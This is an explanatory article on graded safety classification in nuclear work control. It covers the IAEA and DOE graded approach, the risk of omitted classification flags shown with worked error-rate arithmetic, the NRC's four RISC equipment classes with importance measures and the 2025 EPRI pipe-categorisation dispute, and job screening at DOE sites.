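# Graded safety classification and work-control flags in hazardous industries and automated task systems

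## How a safety class becomes a required procedure

Graded safety classification sorts equipment, jobs and changes by the harm that could follow if they went wrong, and sets stricter rules for the more dangerous ones. Nuclear plants, offshore oil platforms and airlines all work this way. The classification has an effect only if it reaches the people who do the job, so each industry records it as a flag, or mark, on a list, permit, maintenance record or work order (the document or database entry that authorises and describes a maintenance job). The flag makes certain procedures, inspections and approvals compulsory. Developers of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, have begun to sort those actions in a similar way.

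### One job, with and without a flag

In a hypothetical case, an operator at a nuclear power plant notices that a motor-driven valve closes slowly and files a repair request. Staff then screen the request, making a quick first decision about what kind of job it is. In *EB 16-15a*, a bulletin from the US nuclear industry's trade association, NEI, screening covers classifying the work, setting its priority and choosing the most efficient way to prepare and carry it out.

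Suppose the screener flags the valve as safety-related, the formal US designation for equipment that a plant relies on to prevent or limit defined accidents. *Use of a Graded Approach in the Application of the Management System*, published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2014, gives worked examples for such cases. In one, from a nuclear plant in a member state, a safety-related job gets the full set of controls. The technician needs a specific qualification and works with the procedure in hand. A more senior person authorises the job, somebody controls which replacement parts go in, and the technician records progress and results in detail. If the order contains a hold point, work stops there for a check. *Work Process Program*, a work procedure from a US nuclear plant, requires the craft worker to notify the right group and make sure that the check is complete before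 going on.

The technician might set a limit switch wrongly, so that the motor stops before the valve has fully shut. With the flag in place, a second person compares the setting with the value in the procedure and will probably catch the mistake.

If the valve, the technician and the mistake were the same but the job had no flag, the order would reach the workshop as ordinary work, which in the IAEA's example means "standard industrial practices". In a separate four-grade scheme in the same publication, work in the lowest grade needs only a handwritten instruction, and the technician's own check is the only verification. Under maintenance guidance from the US Department of Energy (1993), a work document should record authorisation to start, the conditions found, the work done with its test results, the owner's acceptance of the equipment, and final sign-offs. Staff could fill in all of these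 entries for the unflagged job. A test might still expose the fault if someone happened to choose one that measures full closure. But a reviewer who read the finished order would see no gap, because the order did not require a second person.

### The graded approach and its seven factors

This arrangement is generally called the graded approach. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines it as a process in which the strictness of controls is "commensurate, to the extent practicable, with the likelihood and possible consequences" of a loss of control, and with the associated level of risk. The glossary also defines a version for security, which scales protective measures to the harm a malicious act could do.

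American law has a longer formula. Section 830.3 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to contractors at the Department of Energy's nuclear facilities. Under the current text, from the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Safety Management* (2020), contractors match their analysis, documentation and actions to seven factors:

1. how much the matter counts for safety, security and safeguards (the protection and accounting of nuclear material);
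2. the size of the hazard;
3. where the facility stands in its life cycle, from design through to decommissioning;
4. the facility's programmatic mission, meaning the work that the Department wants from it;
5. the facility's particular characteristics;
6. the weight of radiological hazards relative to other kinds;
7. anything else that is relevant.

An older standard, the Department of Energy's *Graded Approach* (1994), explains some of these. Its example for the life cycle is a facility being decommissioned, whose safety report no longer needs extensive documentation of the original design and should concentrate on what the dismantling requires. Its example for mission is a circulating pump that has a minimal safety function but that the facility cannot run without. The Department and its contractor may agree to maintain such a pump more rigorously than safety alone would justify, but they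 may never use an urgent mission to justify less rigour.

*DOE O 414.1D Graded Approach Terminology* (Abbott and Turgeon, 2021) reports a review in which software quality specialists from the Department's contractors found that sites interpreted "particular characteristics", the fifth factor, differently. It proposes deleting the word "particular" or replacing the phrase, and adding the word "risk" to the definition. Risk includes likelihood, which is part of the IAEA's formula but is not named in the seven American factors. The same American rule defines a hazard as a source of danger "without regard to the likelihood or credibility of accident scenarios". A contractor therefore cannot dismiss a hazard at the outset by arguing that an accident is improbable, although probability may be considered later under the seventh factor.

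Neither formula contains weights or a method for adding up the factors, and the 1994 standard states that there is "no cookbook procedure". Two competent engineers could apply all seven factors to the same valve and disagree. The IAEA's *Application of a Graded Approach in Regulating Nuclear Installations* (2021) reports that regulators in different member states also understand and apply the graded approach differently, and that most of the agency's peer reviews of regulators had ended with recommendations or suggestions about it. Immonen's *Graded approach to nuclear safety* (2023), a literature review for the Finnish research centre VTT, concluded that the graded approach was still a concept without an integrated framework.

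### Equipment, tasks and changes

People classify three different kinds of thing, and it is easy to run them together.

Equipment is the simplest to classify because its role seldom changes from day to day. Safety analysts work out what an item does in an accident and classify it accordingly. In the Department of Energy's rule, the top tier, "safety class", is equipment needed to limit the public's exposure to radioactive material. (The name is awkward because elsewhere a safety class is any category in a classification scheme.) The next tier, "safety significant", is equipment that makes a major contribution to worker safety or to defence in depth, the layering of several protections against one accident. EFCOG's *NRC vs. DOE Safety Classification and the Resultant NQA-1 Acceptance Requirements* (2020), from an association of the Department's contractors, explains that the contractor usually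 takes the item's class from the rule and then looks up the applicable quality standard in a departmental order. Commercial nuclear plants in the United States can use a scheme with four equipment classes.

Tasks need their own class because jobs on the same machine differ, as reading a pump's pressure gauge differs from rebuilding the pump. Under the IAEA's 2014 guidance, staff classify the item once and then grade each activity on it. An activity within a class 1 system can be graded below grade 1, and an activity within a less important system can be graded above that system's class. The guidance gives the example of ion-exchange systems, which purify water and need periodic regeneration. Workers use much the same technique whether the system serves a domestic heating tank or the reactor's primary cooling water. A simple procedure is enough for the heating system because a mistake there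 has little effect on safety, but the reactor system needs a more detailed one because a mistake could let resin into the core.

Changes to equipment are handled differently from maintenance. Replacing a valve with an identical one is maintenance, but replacing it with a model that closes more slowly is a change, even though the technician does nearly the same work, because the safety analysts may have assumed the faster valve. The Department of Energy handles changes at its own facilities through the unreviewed safety question process. Staff ask whether an accident or malfunction that the safety analysis already covers could become more likely or more serious, whether one of a different type could occur, and whether the analysis itself may be inadequate. If any answer is yes, the contractor needs the Department's approval before making the change. It can be hard to tell from a work order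 whether a job is maintenance or a change, and one of the Department's sites revised its procedure *Work Package Development* partly to clarify the distinction.

In the IAEA's examples, staff reorganisations receive a grade, just as hardware changes do. A reorganisation that affects the plant's operating limits or licensing documents belongs in grade 1, and the regulator has to approve the revised limits.

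### From hazard to verified control

A hazard leads to a required procedure in five steps. Somebody identifies the hazard, assigns a class and records the class as a flag. The flag triggers the controls, and somebody verifies that the controls were carried out. Official guidance covers most of these steps. The Department of Energy (2014) requires its contractors to define the work, identify and analyse its hazards, and perform it within controls, using approved instructions. The IAEA describes the second step in more detail. Staff look up any existing classification and give the activity a preliminary grade. They then consider whether novelty, complexity, poor access, a record of past failures or heavy use of contractors should change that grade before they make it final.

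Recording the grade, the middle step, gets less attention than assigning it or specifying the controls that suit it. The IAEA's diagram of the process has consecutive boxes for those two steps but none for writing the grade down where the next person will find it. In a small team this may not matter, since the engineer who assigns the grade might also write the procedure. At a large plant, an analyst may have set the grade years earlier in a design document, a planner copies it into a work order, and a technician acts on what the order contains, so the grade can be lost at each handover.

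The flag can trigger controls before the work (training, authorisation, a rehearsal), during it (hold points, step-by-step signatures) and after it (inspection, testing, retention of records). Where the flag is the only trigger, all of these controls depend on the same entry in a single field, so they are less separate as layers of protection than a list of them might suggest.

Verification at the end is only a limited remedy for this, because a verifier normally compares the work done with the list of required work, and that list came from the flag. Signatures have a related weakness, since the signer and the reader may disagree about what a signature certifies. CHPRC, a contractor at the Hanford nuclear site in Washington State, amended its work procedure to clarify what each signature certifies at various points in the process.

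### Classification errors and the default class

A classification error can be an omission, where nobody assigns a class or raises a flag that the rules or the hazard require; an under-classification, where the class is too low; or an over-classification, where the class is too high.

Under-classification and omission can result in exactly the same work on the workshop floor, but they need different remedies. In under-classification, someone assesses the job and chooses too low a category. A second reviewer can challenge that choice, and more training in the criteria helps people who apply them badly. In an omission, nobody applies the criteria, so more training in them does little, and a reviewer may have no decision to challenge. For example, Boeing workers opened a door plug on a 737 without creating the removal record that would have prompted an inspection.

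What then happens to the unclassified job depends on the default class, the treatment that an item or action receives when nobody has classified it. The IAEA's three-grade example shows how easily a lenient default can creep in. A planner begins by asking whether the system is safety-related and whether the work will affect its operation. For jobs that do not qualify for full controls, the planner goes on to four more questions:

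- Is there a significant risk to workers that the existing safety rules do not cover?
- Does a regulation demand specific additional controls?
- Would a mistake cost more than $1.5 million?
- Is the work unique or complex enough to need additional controls?

Answering yes to any of these questions adds specific controls for that risk. If every answer is no, the job goes ahead under standard industrial practices.

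If the work-order software stores "not safety-related" as an empty field, a job that a planner assessed and found not safety-related looks the same as a job that nobody assessed. Both can then receive the same treatment, which is reasonable for the first job but can leave the second under-classified without anyone having made a judgement.

The obvious alternative is a strict default, where the software refuses to release an order with an empty field or applies the full controls until a qualified person lowers the class. An omission then delays the job instead of weakening its protection. But people waiting for a job to start will learn which answer releases it, and some will enter "no" out of habit. The database no longer has empty fields, but some orders that would have had one are now carelessly under-classified. These entries are at least visible and have a name attached, so an auditor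 can check a sample.

Over-classification does less obvious damage. One over-classified job wastes an inspector's afternoon, but thousands of them occupy the people needed for dangerous work, and technicians learn that the flag usually means nothing.

### Why grade, and how far

In its 2021 publication, the IAEA calls the graded approach essential because regulators' resources are generally limited. Plant owners' resources are limited too. The IAEA's *Effective work management for sustaining operational excellence at nuclear power plants* (2024) begins with the economic pressure that competitive electricity markets put on nuclear generation. A plant that required a rehearsal and independent verification even for repairing a dripping tap would have to hire many more qualified people or take them away from work on the reactor.

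Another claim, which is harder to prove, is that uniform strictness makes people worse at spotting what matters. The Department of Energy relied on it in 2020 when it stopped using a reduction in the "margin of safety" as one of the tests for an unreviewed safety question. Commenters recommended a different approach and pointed out that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses commercial plants, had developed extra criteria when it made a similar change. The Department replied that the test had a long history of bringing no safety benefit, that it produced no positive findings of its own, and that the effort spent on such a vague criterion could leave operations less safe overall. The Department gave no figures, and it was defending a rule that it expected to count as deregulation. Its argument is plausible, but it is testimony from an experienced party with an interest in the answer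 rather than a measurement.

The opposite worry is that organisations will use grading as an excuse to skip requirements. The Department's contractors use the phrase "grade to zero" for grading a requirement down to nothing. Abbott and Turgeon's group asked for a better definition of the phrase so that it would not become a "catch all" for not following requirements. The group also wanted the Department to separate the decision about whether a requirement applies from the decision about how rigorously to meet it. Immonen notes that under the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' nuclear quality standard, an organisation starts grading only after it has determined that the requirement applies.

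Official guidance sets several such limits. Under the IAEA's guidance, staff may adjust how they meet a management requirement but may not exclude one. Adequate training, for example, is always compulsory, but its nature and detail can vary. Section 830.7 of the American rule requires Department of Energy contractors to document the basis for their grading and submit it. It also forbids grading in the unreviewed safety question process and in the technical safety requirements, which are the limits and required actions for operating a facility safely. The Department explained this wording in the Federal Register (2001) after commenters asked where contractors were supposed to grade. One sensible reason for the first ban is that the unreviewed safety question process is itself a sorting step. If contractors could apply it lightly to changes that looked minor, they would be assuming the result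 that the process is meant to determine.

According to Immonen, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission insists that grading applies requirements in proportion to risk and does not relax them. Yet it also lets an applicant propose that a detailed requirement need not be met because the design already meets an overarching safety requirement. This may be good engineering, but it means that people cannot decide whether a particular inspection should go ahead just by citing the principle that grading is not relaxation.

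There is also real pressure to cut rigour. In January, the industrial hygienists' association AIHA (2026) reported that the Department of Energy was proposing to loosen a related rule on worker safety, having called some of its welding standards "overly conservative". The Department has treated the nuclear safety rule more cautiously. In May it left that rule out of a scheme to put expiry dates on its regulations, partly because the federal system of financial protection for nuclear accidents depends on it (Department of Energy, *Zero Based Regulating*, 2026).

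### Three checks behind one flag

An omitted flag can matter more than a weak inspection. The example below shows why, using rates invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

Suppose a technician makes an error on a job that ought to carry a flag. Three checks follow. The technician looks over the work (self-checking), a colleague looks at it too (peer checking), and another qualified person later confirms the result separately (independent verification). The IAEA lists all three among its example controls for the higher grades of operating work, and Ameren, which runs the Callaway nuclear plant in Missouri, lists them as separate practices in its staff handbook. Let each check miss a fraction *m* of errors, with *m* = 10%. If the misses are independent of one another, the share of errors that gets past all three is

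*m*³ = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now let all three checks depend on one flag, and let staff omit that flag on a fraction *f* of the jobs that need it, with *f* = 2%. On those jobs nobody checks anything and every error gets through. On the other 98% the three checks work as before:

*f* + (1 − *f*)*m*³ = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.02098, or about 2.1%.

Out of 10,000 errors, about 210 now get through instead of 10, 200 of them because the flag is missing. Varying the inputs shows where an improvement would be worthwhile.

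| Arrangement | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Three checks, flag never omitted | 0.1% |
| Three checks, flag omitted 2% of the time | 2.1% |
| As above, but each check misses only 1% | 2.0% |
| As above, with a fourth check that misses 10% like the others | 2.0% |
| Three checks, flag omitted 1% of the time | 1.1% |
| Three checks, flag omitted 2% of the time, self-check always done | 0.3% |

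Making every check ten times better, or adding a fourth, barely reduces the number of errors that get through. Halving the number of omitted flags nearly halves it. The arrangement in the last row prevents most of these errors by applying one check whether or not the task is flagged. This is close to the IAEA's table for operating work, which prescribes self-checking in every grade.

The same calculations somewhat weaken the case for grading. If a plant applied all three checks to every job, it would need no flag, so nobody could forget to set one. Its checkers would be busier and presumably less alert, but each would have to miss about 28% of errors, nearly three times the original rate, before the uniform system let through as many errors as the flagged one. This comparison leaves out money and staff time, which may well decide the matter.

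The 2.1% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. Treating the three checks as independent is generous, because a colleague who has just watched the technician tick a box may only glance at the work. If the checks always missed the same errors, 10% would get through even with a perfect flag, and omissions would raise that only to about 11.8%. Omitted flags account for most of the uncaught errors when the checks are good. The calculation also assumes that nobody notices the omission, but an experienced technician who recognises a safety-related valve may well ask for a second person anyway, which would lower the figure. Finally, it assumes that omissions are no more common on jobs where errors are likely. Unfamiliar jobs are probably both harder to classify and easier to get wrong, which would push the true figure above 2.1%.

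Organisations sometimes choose to rely more on a single sorting step. Until it revised its rule in 2020, the Department of Energy approved each contractor's annual update of the safety analysis as well as the individual changes that raised an unreviewed safety question. The revision dropped the annual approval. Commenters warned that this would place more emphasis on carrying out the unreviewed safety question process effectively, and the Department agreed and said it intended this.

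## Four safety classes for equipment in US nuclear plants

US commercial nuclear plants also began by sorting equipment into two groups, safety-related and everything else. The sorting is based on a fixed list of accidents, called design basis events. Designers assume that each one happens and give little explicit thought to how likely it is.

Safety-related equipment must meet what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls special treatment requirements. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) defines these as requirements that give more assurance than normal industrial practice that equipment will do its job in an accident. They cover examination techniques, testing, documentation, staff qualifications and independent oversight. Many exist because direct testing cannot show whether the equipment would work in an accident. For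 example, a plant cannot shake an installed pump as an earthquake would, so it relies on evidence about how the manufacturer designed and built the pump.

Plants later gained another way to judge the importance of equipment, the probabilistic risk assessment. It models how equipment failures and human errors combine into accident sequences and estimates how often each sequence would damage the reactor core. The *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), from the trade association Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), reports that these assessments showed that some safety-related equipment matters little to safety, while some equipment without that label matters a good deal. Section 50.69 of title 10, which the NRC adopted in 2004, lets plant owners adjust for both.

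### Why South Texas asked for relief

The company that runs the South Texas Project nuclear plant had tried to deal with the first mismatch years earlier. In March 1996 it asked the NRC for permission to use its risk model to grade quality assurance within the safety-related category, and the NRC agreed in November 1997.

The company then found that this saved less than it had hoped. It could reduce quality assurance on a part of low significance, but a replacement still had to meet the earthquake rules, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) pressure vessel code, and environmental qualification, which means proof that equipment will work in the heat, steam and radiation of an accident. Each of these requirements applied separately to parts labeled safety-related, so relaxing one left the others in force. In July 1999 the company asked for an exemption from many of them at once,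 and the NRC granted it in August 2001.

The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Supporting Proposed 10 CFR 50.69* calls the review of that request a "proof-of-concept". The agency chose to write a rule rather than keep granting exemptions plant by plant because it judged that enough owners were interested. It considered redefining "safety-related" but decided against it, partly because an owner might adopt the new scheme for only some systems, and the term would then have had two meanings in one plant's documents. The rule keeps the existing label and adds a second one.

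Plants adopted the rule more slowly than that interest suggested. The owner of the pilot plant, Vogtle in Georgia, applied in August 2012, and the NRC finished its evaluation in December 2014, ten years after issuing the rule.

### The four classes

The second label depends on whether an item performs a safety-significant function, one whose loss or deterioration could seriously weaken defence in depth, reduce safety margins or increase risk. Combining the two labels gives four "risk-informed safety classes" (RISC).

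| Class | Older label | Safety significance | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | High | Special treatment stays; the owner also checks that it supports the performance assumed in the categorisation |
| RISC-2 | Non-safety-related | High | Any existing special treatment stays; the owner makes the same check |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | A general duty to keep the item capable of its job replaces much of the special treatment |
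| RISC-4 | Non-safety-related | Low | The listed special requirements no longer apply, and the rule adds none |

The savings for owners come from RISC-3 items, which no longer have to meet the NRC's main quality assurance rules or its environmental qualification rules. Owners must still have "reasonable confidence" that each item would work in an accident or earthquake, and they must inspect it, test it and correct faults. The NRC acknowledged in its 2006 guidance that this provides less assurance. Owners may not remove an item or let it lose its function.

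The difference affects how an owner buys spare parts. *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025), from EPRI, the power industry's research institute, describes industry guidance that lets an owner buy an industrial-grade version of a RISC-3 part from a supplier without a nuclear quality programme. Under this guidance, the part needs no further evaluation if it is physically and functionally the same as the old one.

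The owner has extra duties for equipment in RISC-2. Some of this equipment has never had special treatment, so the owner concentrates on the functions that the categorisation relies on. The owner must monitor how RISC-1 and RISC-2 items perform and report to the NRC any event that prevented, or would have prevented, one of them from performing a safety-significant function.

The scheme is voluntary. As of 8 July 2026, *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* in the Code of Federal Regulations has the same four classes, and its source note lists no amendment since 2004.

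### From the risk model to the expert panel

An owner who wants to use the rule applies for a licence amendment. The NRC reviews the sorting process but does not approve the class of each component. The owner then chooses which systems to sort but must sort each one as a whole, because a component can serve several functions in its system and a review of selected parts might miss one.

In the Nuclear Energy Institute's method, engineers first list the system's functions and assign every tagged item to at least one. If an item fits none of them, they create a new function for it, so that no item is left out of the review just because nobody remembered what it was for.

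The engineers next assess risk. The rule requires the plant's risk model to pass peer review and to cover at least the accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant at full power. The guideline also requires the engineers to consider fires, earthquakes, other external hazards such as tornadoes and floods, and the risks while the reactor is shut down. They assess all five kinds of risk separately because a pessimistic estimate for one could otherwise hide an item's importance for another.

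Where a plant has no probabilistic model for one of the last four, its engineers can use a simpler screening analysis, but then everything the analysis relies on counts as safety-significant. For example, a barrier against debris thrown by tornadoes might rank low in a full model if tornadoes are rare at the site, but it ranks high under the simpler method however rare they are. The owner therefore gets less relief than a full model might allow.

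Safety-related items that still look unimportant go through a defence-in-depth assessment, which uses fixed criteria to check that enough redundancy and diversity would remain. The results then go to a panel whose combined expertise must cover risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The panel can raise an item from low to high on its own judgement, but in most cases it cannot lower one. It has some discretion to do so when the only evidence for a high class comes from a single source, such as the earthquake model, and the item's importance across all hazards is small. If panel members believe that the engineers evaluated an item wrongly, they can send it back for re-evaluation.

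### Two measures of importance and one pump

The risk model estimates the core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year. Engineers usually calculate two importance measures from the model to rank components.

Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of the core damage frequency that comes from accident sequences in which the component fails. For a simple model this equals the fraction by which the frequency would drop if the component never failed:

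Fussell-Vesely = (baseline frequency − frequency if it never fails) ÷ baseline frequency

Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the frequency would rise if the component always failed:

Risk achievement worth = frequency if it always fails ÷ baseline frequency

A hypothetical plant has a baseline core damage frequency of 1.000 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or one accident in 100,000 years. The frequency would be 0.997 × 10⁻⁵ if a particular pump never failed and 4 × 10⁻⁵ if it always failed.

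Fussell-Vesely = (1.000 − 0.997) ÷ 1.000 = 0.003

Risk achievement worth = 4 ÷ 1 = 4

The Nuclear Energy Institute's guideline sets three thresholds, and a component that exceeds any one of them is a candidate for the high class:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, summed over all the ways in which the component can fail;
- a risk achievement worth above 2 for any single way of failing;
- a risk achievement worth above 20 for a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several similar components together.

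The pump scores below the first threshold but at twice the second. A plant that used only Fussell-Vesely would rate it low, but under the guideline it is a candidate for the high class. If the final rating is high, the pump belongs in RISC-1 if it is safety-related and in RISC-2 otherwise.

The measures disagree because this pump is very reliable but its failure would be serious. The figures imply that it fails about once in 1,000 demands (0.003 ÷ 3.003). Its Fussell-Vesely importance is low because it rarely fails, whereas its risk achievement worth is calculated as if it had already failed. Special treatment may be one reason the pump is so reliable, so relying on Fussell-Vesely alone could justify removing treatment that helps keep the value low. If the owner relaxed the treatment and the pump then failed three times as often, its Fussell-Vesely importance would rise to about 0.009, well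 over the threshold.

A component can also be important despite a low risk achievement worth. In the guideline's example, a valve has a risk achievement worth of 1.7, but its Fussell-Vesely values add up to 0.01082. Its common-cause value is 54, so two similar valves that could fail along with it also become candidates for the high class.

Both measures are ratios, so a high baseline can make an important component rank low. If the same pump were in a plant whose baseline was 10 × 10⁻⁵ a year because other equipment there was worse, its permanent failure would still add 3 × 10⁻⁵ a year. But its risk achievement worth would be 1.3 and its Fussell-Vesely importance 0.0003, both low. The guideline addresses one version of this problem. If a pessimistic flood analysis dominates the total, engineers calculate the measures again without it, and exceeding a threshold in either calculation is enough.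 Recalculating does not help at a plant where the high baseline is real and comes from many sources.

Engineers also rerun the model with high and low values for human error and common-cause failure, and again with no equipment out of service for maintenance, to check whether an assumption made an item seem less important than it is. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, a letter from one of the agency's advisory committees, cautions that different measures give different insights. It adds that the expert panel decides the final class, using plant information as well as the numbers.

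### Many small risks together

Thresholds for individual components do not limit their combined risk. If 100 components in the low class each had a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.003 and had no accident sequences in common, together they would account for 30% of the core damage frequency. If their failure rates tripled, the frequency would rise by 60%, from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ a year.

In the final sensitivity study, engineers look for this effect by multiplying the failure rates of all the low-class items in the model together, by a factor that EPRI gives as 3, and checking whether the increase in risk is acceptable. The guideline describes such a simultaneous decline as extremely unlikely, because staff would notice the increasing failures and act long before every item had deteriorated.

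That argument is fair for pumps that fail to start in a monthly test, but weaker for a pump's ability to survive an earthquake or a room full of steam. Special treatment exists largely because monthly tests do not measure that ability. The factor of 3 is also an assumption about the effect of relaxed treatment and is not based on measurements.

After the equipment is sorted, the owner must review changes to the plant and operating experience at least once every two refuelling outages, and update the risk model and the classes where necessary. For RISC-3 items, the owner also compares inspection and test data with the failure rates assumed in the study. If real performance approaches those rates, the owner has to adjust the treatment or the categorisation.

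### Equipment that nobody has categorised

Equipment in a system that the owner has not sorted keeps its old label and its old treatment. A safety-related item keeps its special treatment until the owner has documented a case for removing it, as the Code of Federal Regulations requires. Even in a system under review, engineers following the guideline put a safety-related item in RISC-1 unless they can develop a basis for RISC-3. Forgetting to categorise such an item costs the owner money but removes no protection. However, this default depends on the old label being correct and on maintenance workers knowing it. At the Salem plant in 1983, workers were maintaining a safety breaker as ordinary equipment.

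For a non-safety-related item, the same default is lenient. If the hypothetical pump has no safety-related label and sits in an unsorted system, its risk achievement worth of 4 does not affect its treatment under this rule. A review would probably put it in RISC-2, where the owner would have to monitor it and report serious failures. Plants generally apply a subset of the quality rules to a middle group known as "important to safety", which includes some equipment of this kind, but only items that somebody has already recognised as mattering to safety.

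Owners have little financial reason to look for important unlabelled items. They choose systems by expected benefit, and the savings come from RISC-3, while RISC-2 adds work. A sensible owner would start with a system full of safety-related parts that hardly affect risk. The requirement to sort whole systems helps somewhat, because the review then also covers any important unlabelled items in the chosen system.

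The review also has a lenient default, in which engineers treat an item as a candidate for the low class for a hazard if none of the analyses for that hazard includes it. A safety-related item still goes through the defence-in-depth assessment. For other items, the panel may be the only remaining check, since the study that multiplies failure rates covers only equipment in the risk model. An important item is therefore most likely to go unnoticed if it lacks the safety-related label and is missing from the risk model.

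### The 2025 dispute over pipes and flooding

Pipes, tanks and valve bodies are hard to rank in this way, because risk models are less suited to components whose only job is to hold pressure. Plants that use the rule have relied on a separate method, first approved for the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2009. Engineers assume that a pipe has broken and estimate the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the break leads to core damage. If that probability is above 1 in 10,000, the pipe belongs in the high class.

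This method deliberately leaves out how often pipes break. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for a Topical Report* (2025) explains that how a pipe is treated, including repair and replacement, affects that frequency. A class based only on consequences stays valid when the treatment changes, so the method avoids the circularity in the pump's Fussell-Vesely figure.

In August 2023 EPRI submitted an alternative with what became 14 criteria. Most described kinds of equipment that should always rank high, and three used results from the plant's own risk model. A component that met any criterion provisionally went into the high class, and everything else went into the low class. This nearly reverses the guideline's presumption that a safety-related item ranks high until somebody shows otherwise.

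The NRC staff objected in January 2025, in questions that EPRI reproduced in its reply. The criteria based on the risk model weighed consequences against frequency, so a pipe expected to rupture once in 100 million years could rank low even if the rupture were certain to damage the core. Components would also have ranked low in some areas where flooding analyses gave a break more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing core damage. The owner could then repair these components with non-metallic materials that had no significant operating record, or with lower-quality materials whose failure rates were unknown. The staff asked EPRI either to justify its handling of such components or to set minimum repair standards for them.

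The staff had good reason for concern. In an audit, they had found many ASME Class 3 components in high-risk flood zones. Class 3 is the lowest of the three main code classes for nuclear pressure equipment. The existing method ranked these components high, but the original criteria could have ranked them low.

EPRI replied in April 2025 with changes and a defence. It reworded two criteria for cooling systems to make clear that they cover any component whose break could disable both redundant trains through flooding or spray. It also deleted two of the three criteria that used the risk model and expanded the third. Under the third, a component would rank high if it contributed more than 10⁻⁶ a year to the core damage frequency, or if its failure had more than a 1 in 100 chance of leading to core damage. The corresponding limits for large early releases of radioactive material are ten times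 lower. Twelve criteria remained, including one for the supports that hold pipes and components in place.

EPRI responded that high consequence is not the same as high risk, and that owners who ignore frequency spend too much effort on pipes that hardly affect safety. It added that owners usually replace parts with others of the same kind, that design controls still apply to RISC-3 repairs, and that the sensitivity study triples the failure rates. These points are reasonable for ordinary repairs, but they answer the worry about unfamiliar materials less well, because EPRI's rupture frequencies come from past service experience and nobody has shown that a novel repair would fail at most three times as often.

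EPRI also complained that the staff had misdescribed the expanded criterion, which EPRI said only assigns components to the high class. The criterion is worded that way, but a component that meets no criterion ranks low by default, so raising the threshold of any criterion can put more components in the low class.

In July 2025 the NRC staff found that the revised criteria gave results similar to those of the existing method for reactors first licensed to operate before the end of 2018. The staff acknowledged that the new consequence limit, which is a hundred times looser than the old one, was less conservative when taken alone. They accepted the criterion based on the risk model only as a backup to the ten criteria that describe equipment. They also endorsed a condition that a watertight door the analysis relies on to contain a flood must rank high or stay uncategorised unless an evaluation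 shows that losing it would not significantly increase risk.

The looser limit could still move some equipment to a different class. A hypothetical pipe that ruptures once in 100,000 years, with a 1 in 200 chance of core damage each time, contributes 5 × 10⁻⁸ a year to the core damage frequency. The old method ranks this pipe high, but the new one ranks it low unless one of the first ten criteria applies. EPRI based those ten criteria on experience with existing plant designs, and the staff require owners of newer designs to show that the criteria also suit their plants.

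## Screening jobs at US Energy Department nuclear sites

Staff at the Department of Energy's nuclear sites have to classify the job itself, because much of the work there happens only once. The sites include laboratories, a waste repository and old plutonium plants that contractors are closing down. Equipment lists suit a power station, which runs the same pumps and pipes for decades, but they cannot assign a class to a job such as draining a particular acid tank for the last time.

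The Department manages safety at the site, facility and activity levels. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees the defence sites, points out that safe work is planned at the activity level. The Department of Energy (2014) has acknowledged that this planning is hard. In its study of defence nuclear facilities, it noted that many of the hazards there are unique to its missions, and it identified deficiencies in how contractors planned individual jobs.

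### From a request to a released job

*Activity-Level Work Planning and Control Implementation* (2014) is the Department of Energy's handbook on planning jobs at nuclear facilities in the top three of four hazard categories. Contractors do not have to follow it. The Department last updated the handbook in June 2014 and lists it as current, but this alone does not show whether the orders behind it have changed.

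The Department of Energy's *Integration of Hazard Analyses* (2020) takes several definitions from the handbook. Activity-level work is any job, task or sub-task where hazards are present, or where the work or its surroundings introduce them. The definition covers research, construction and decommissioning as well as maintenance, whoever employs the worker. A job hazards analysis is a document that identifies the hazards of one such activity as a whole, its separate steps and its location, and sets controls for them.

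Suppose a team has to cut a length of disused pipe out of a former processing building. The planner first defines the scope: which pipe to cut, where, and with what tools. A vague scope weakens every later step, because "remove old piping" could mean a dry drain or a line that once carried acid.

The next step is screening, which the Department of Energy's *Streamlining Activity-Level Hazard Analysis* (2003) describes as an effective approach that many sites use. It says the analysis should cover every source of hazard, from chemicals and radioactive material to physical strain. At one site, the responsible manager checks whether the job is "skill-based", meaning that the site's standing analyses already cover its hazards. If so, the manager documents that decision and the job needs no detailed analysis of its own.

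The screening also helps determine how much planning a job gets. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, the repository where both of the accidents described below happened, staff screened and prioritised each repair request at a daily meeting. They then classed accepted jobs as minor maintenance, expedited work or planned work. These names refer to size and urgency more than to danger, although planners also helped prepare a hazard analysis for the job.

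The planner now chooses controls for the pipe. The 2020 handbook gives the traditional order of preference: eliminating the hazard or substituting something less dangerous, reducing the amount of hazardous material, adding engineered protection, setting rules and procedures, and finally using personal protective equipment. Flushing the pipe before anyone cuts it is therefore better than giving the worker a face shield. Once reviewers are satisfied with the plan, a manager releases the job.

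Then the team cuts the pipe, which everyone believed was empty, and liquid drips out. The hazard analysis no longer fits the job, although the written scope still does. Berkeley Lab, a Department laboratory in California, requires people to keep examining an activity and its controls, and to change any controls that prove ineffective. For the pipe team, that means stopping and sending the job back for another screening.

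This last step is easy to miss. The paperwork requires someone to answer the screening questions at the start of a job, but if the job changes partway through, it keeps its old class until someone notices that the earlier answers are out of date.

### Two screening tools at a plutonium plant

The Department of Energy's *Integration of Environment, Safety, and Health into Facility Disposition Activities* (2005) is a standard on closing down old facilities. It lists most rules by type of hazard, because the rules for deactivating a plutonium plant may be entirely different from those for decommissioning a guard house that contains asbestos. It also lists "crosscutting" rules, such as those on quality assurance, that do not depend on the hazard.

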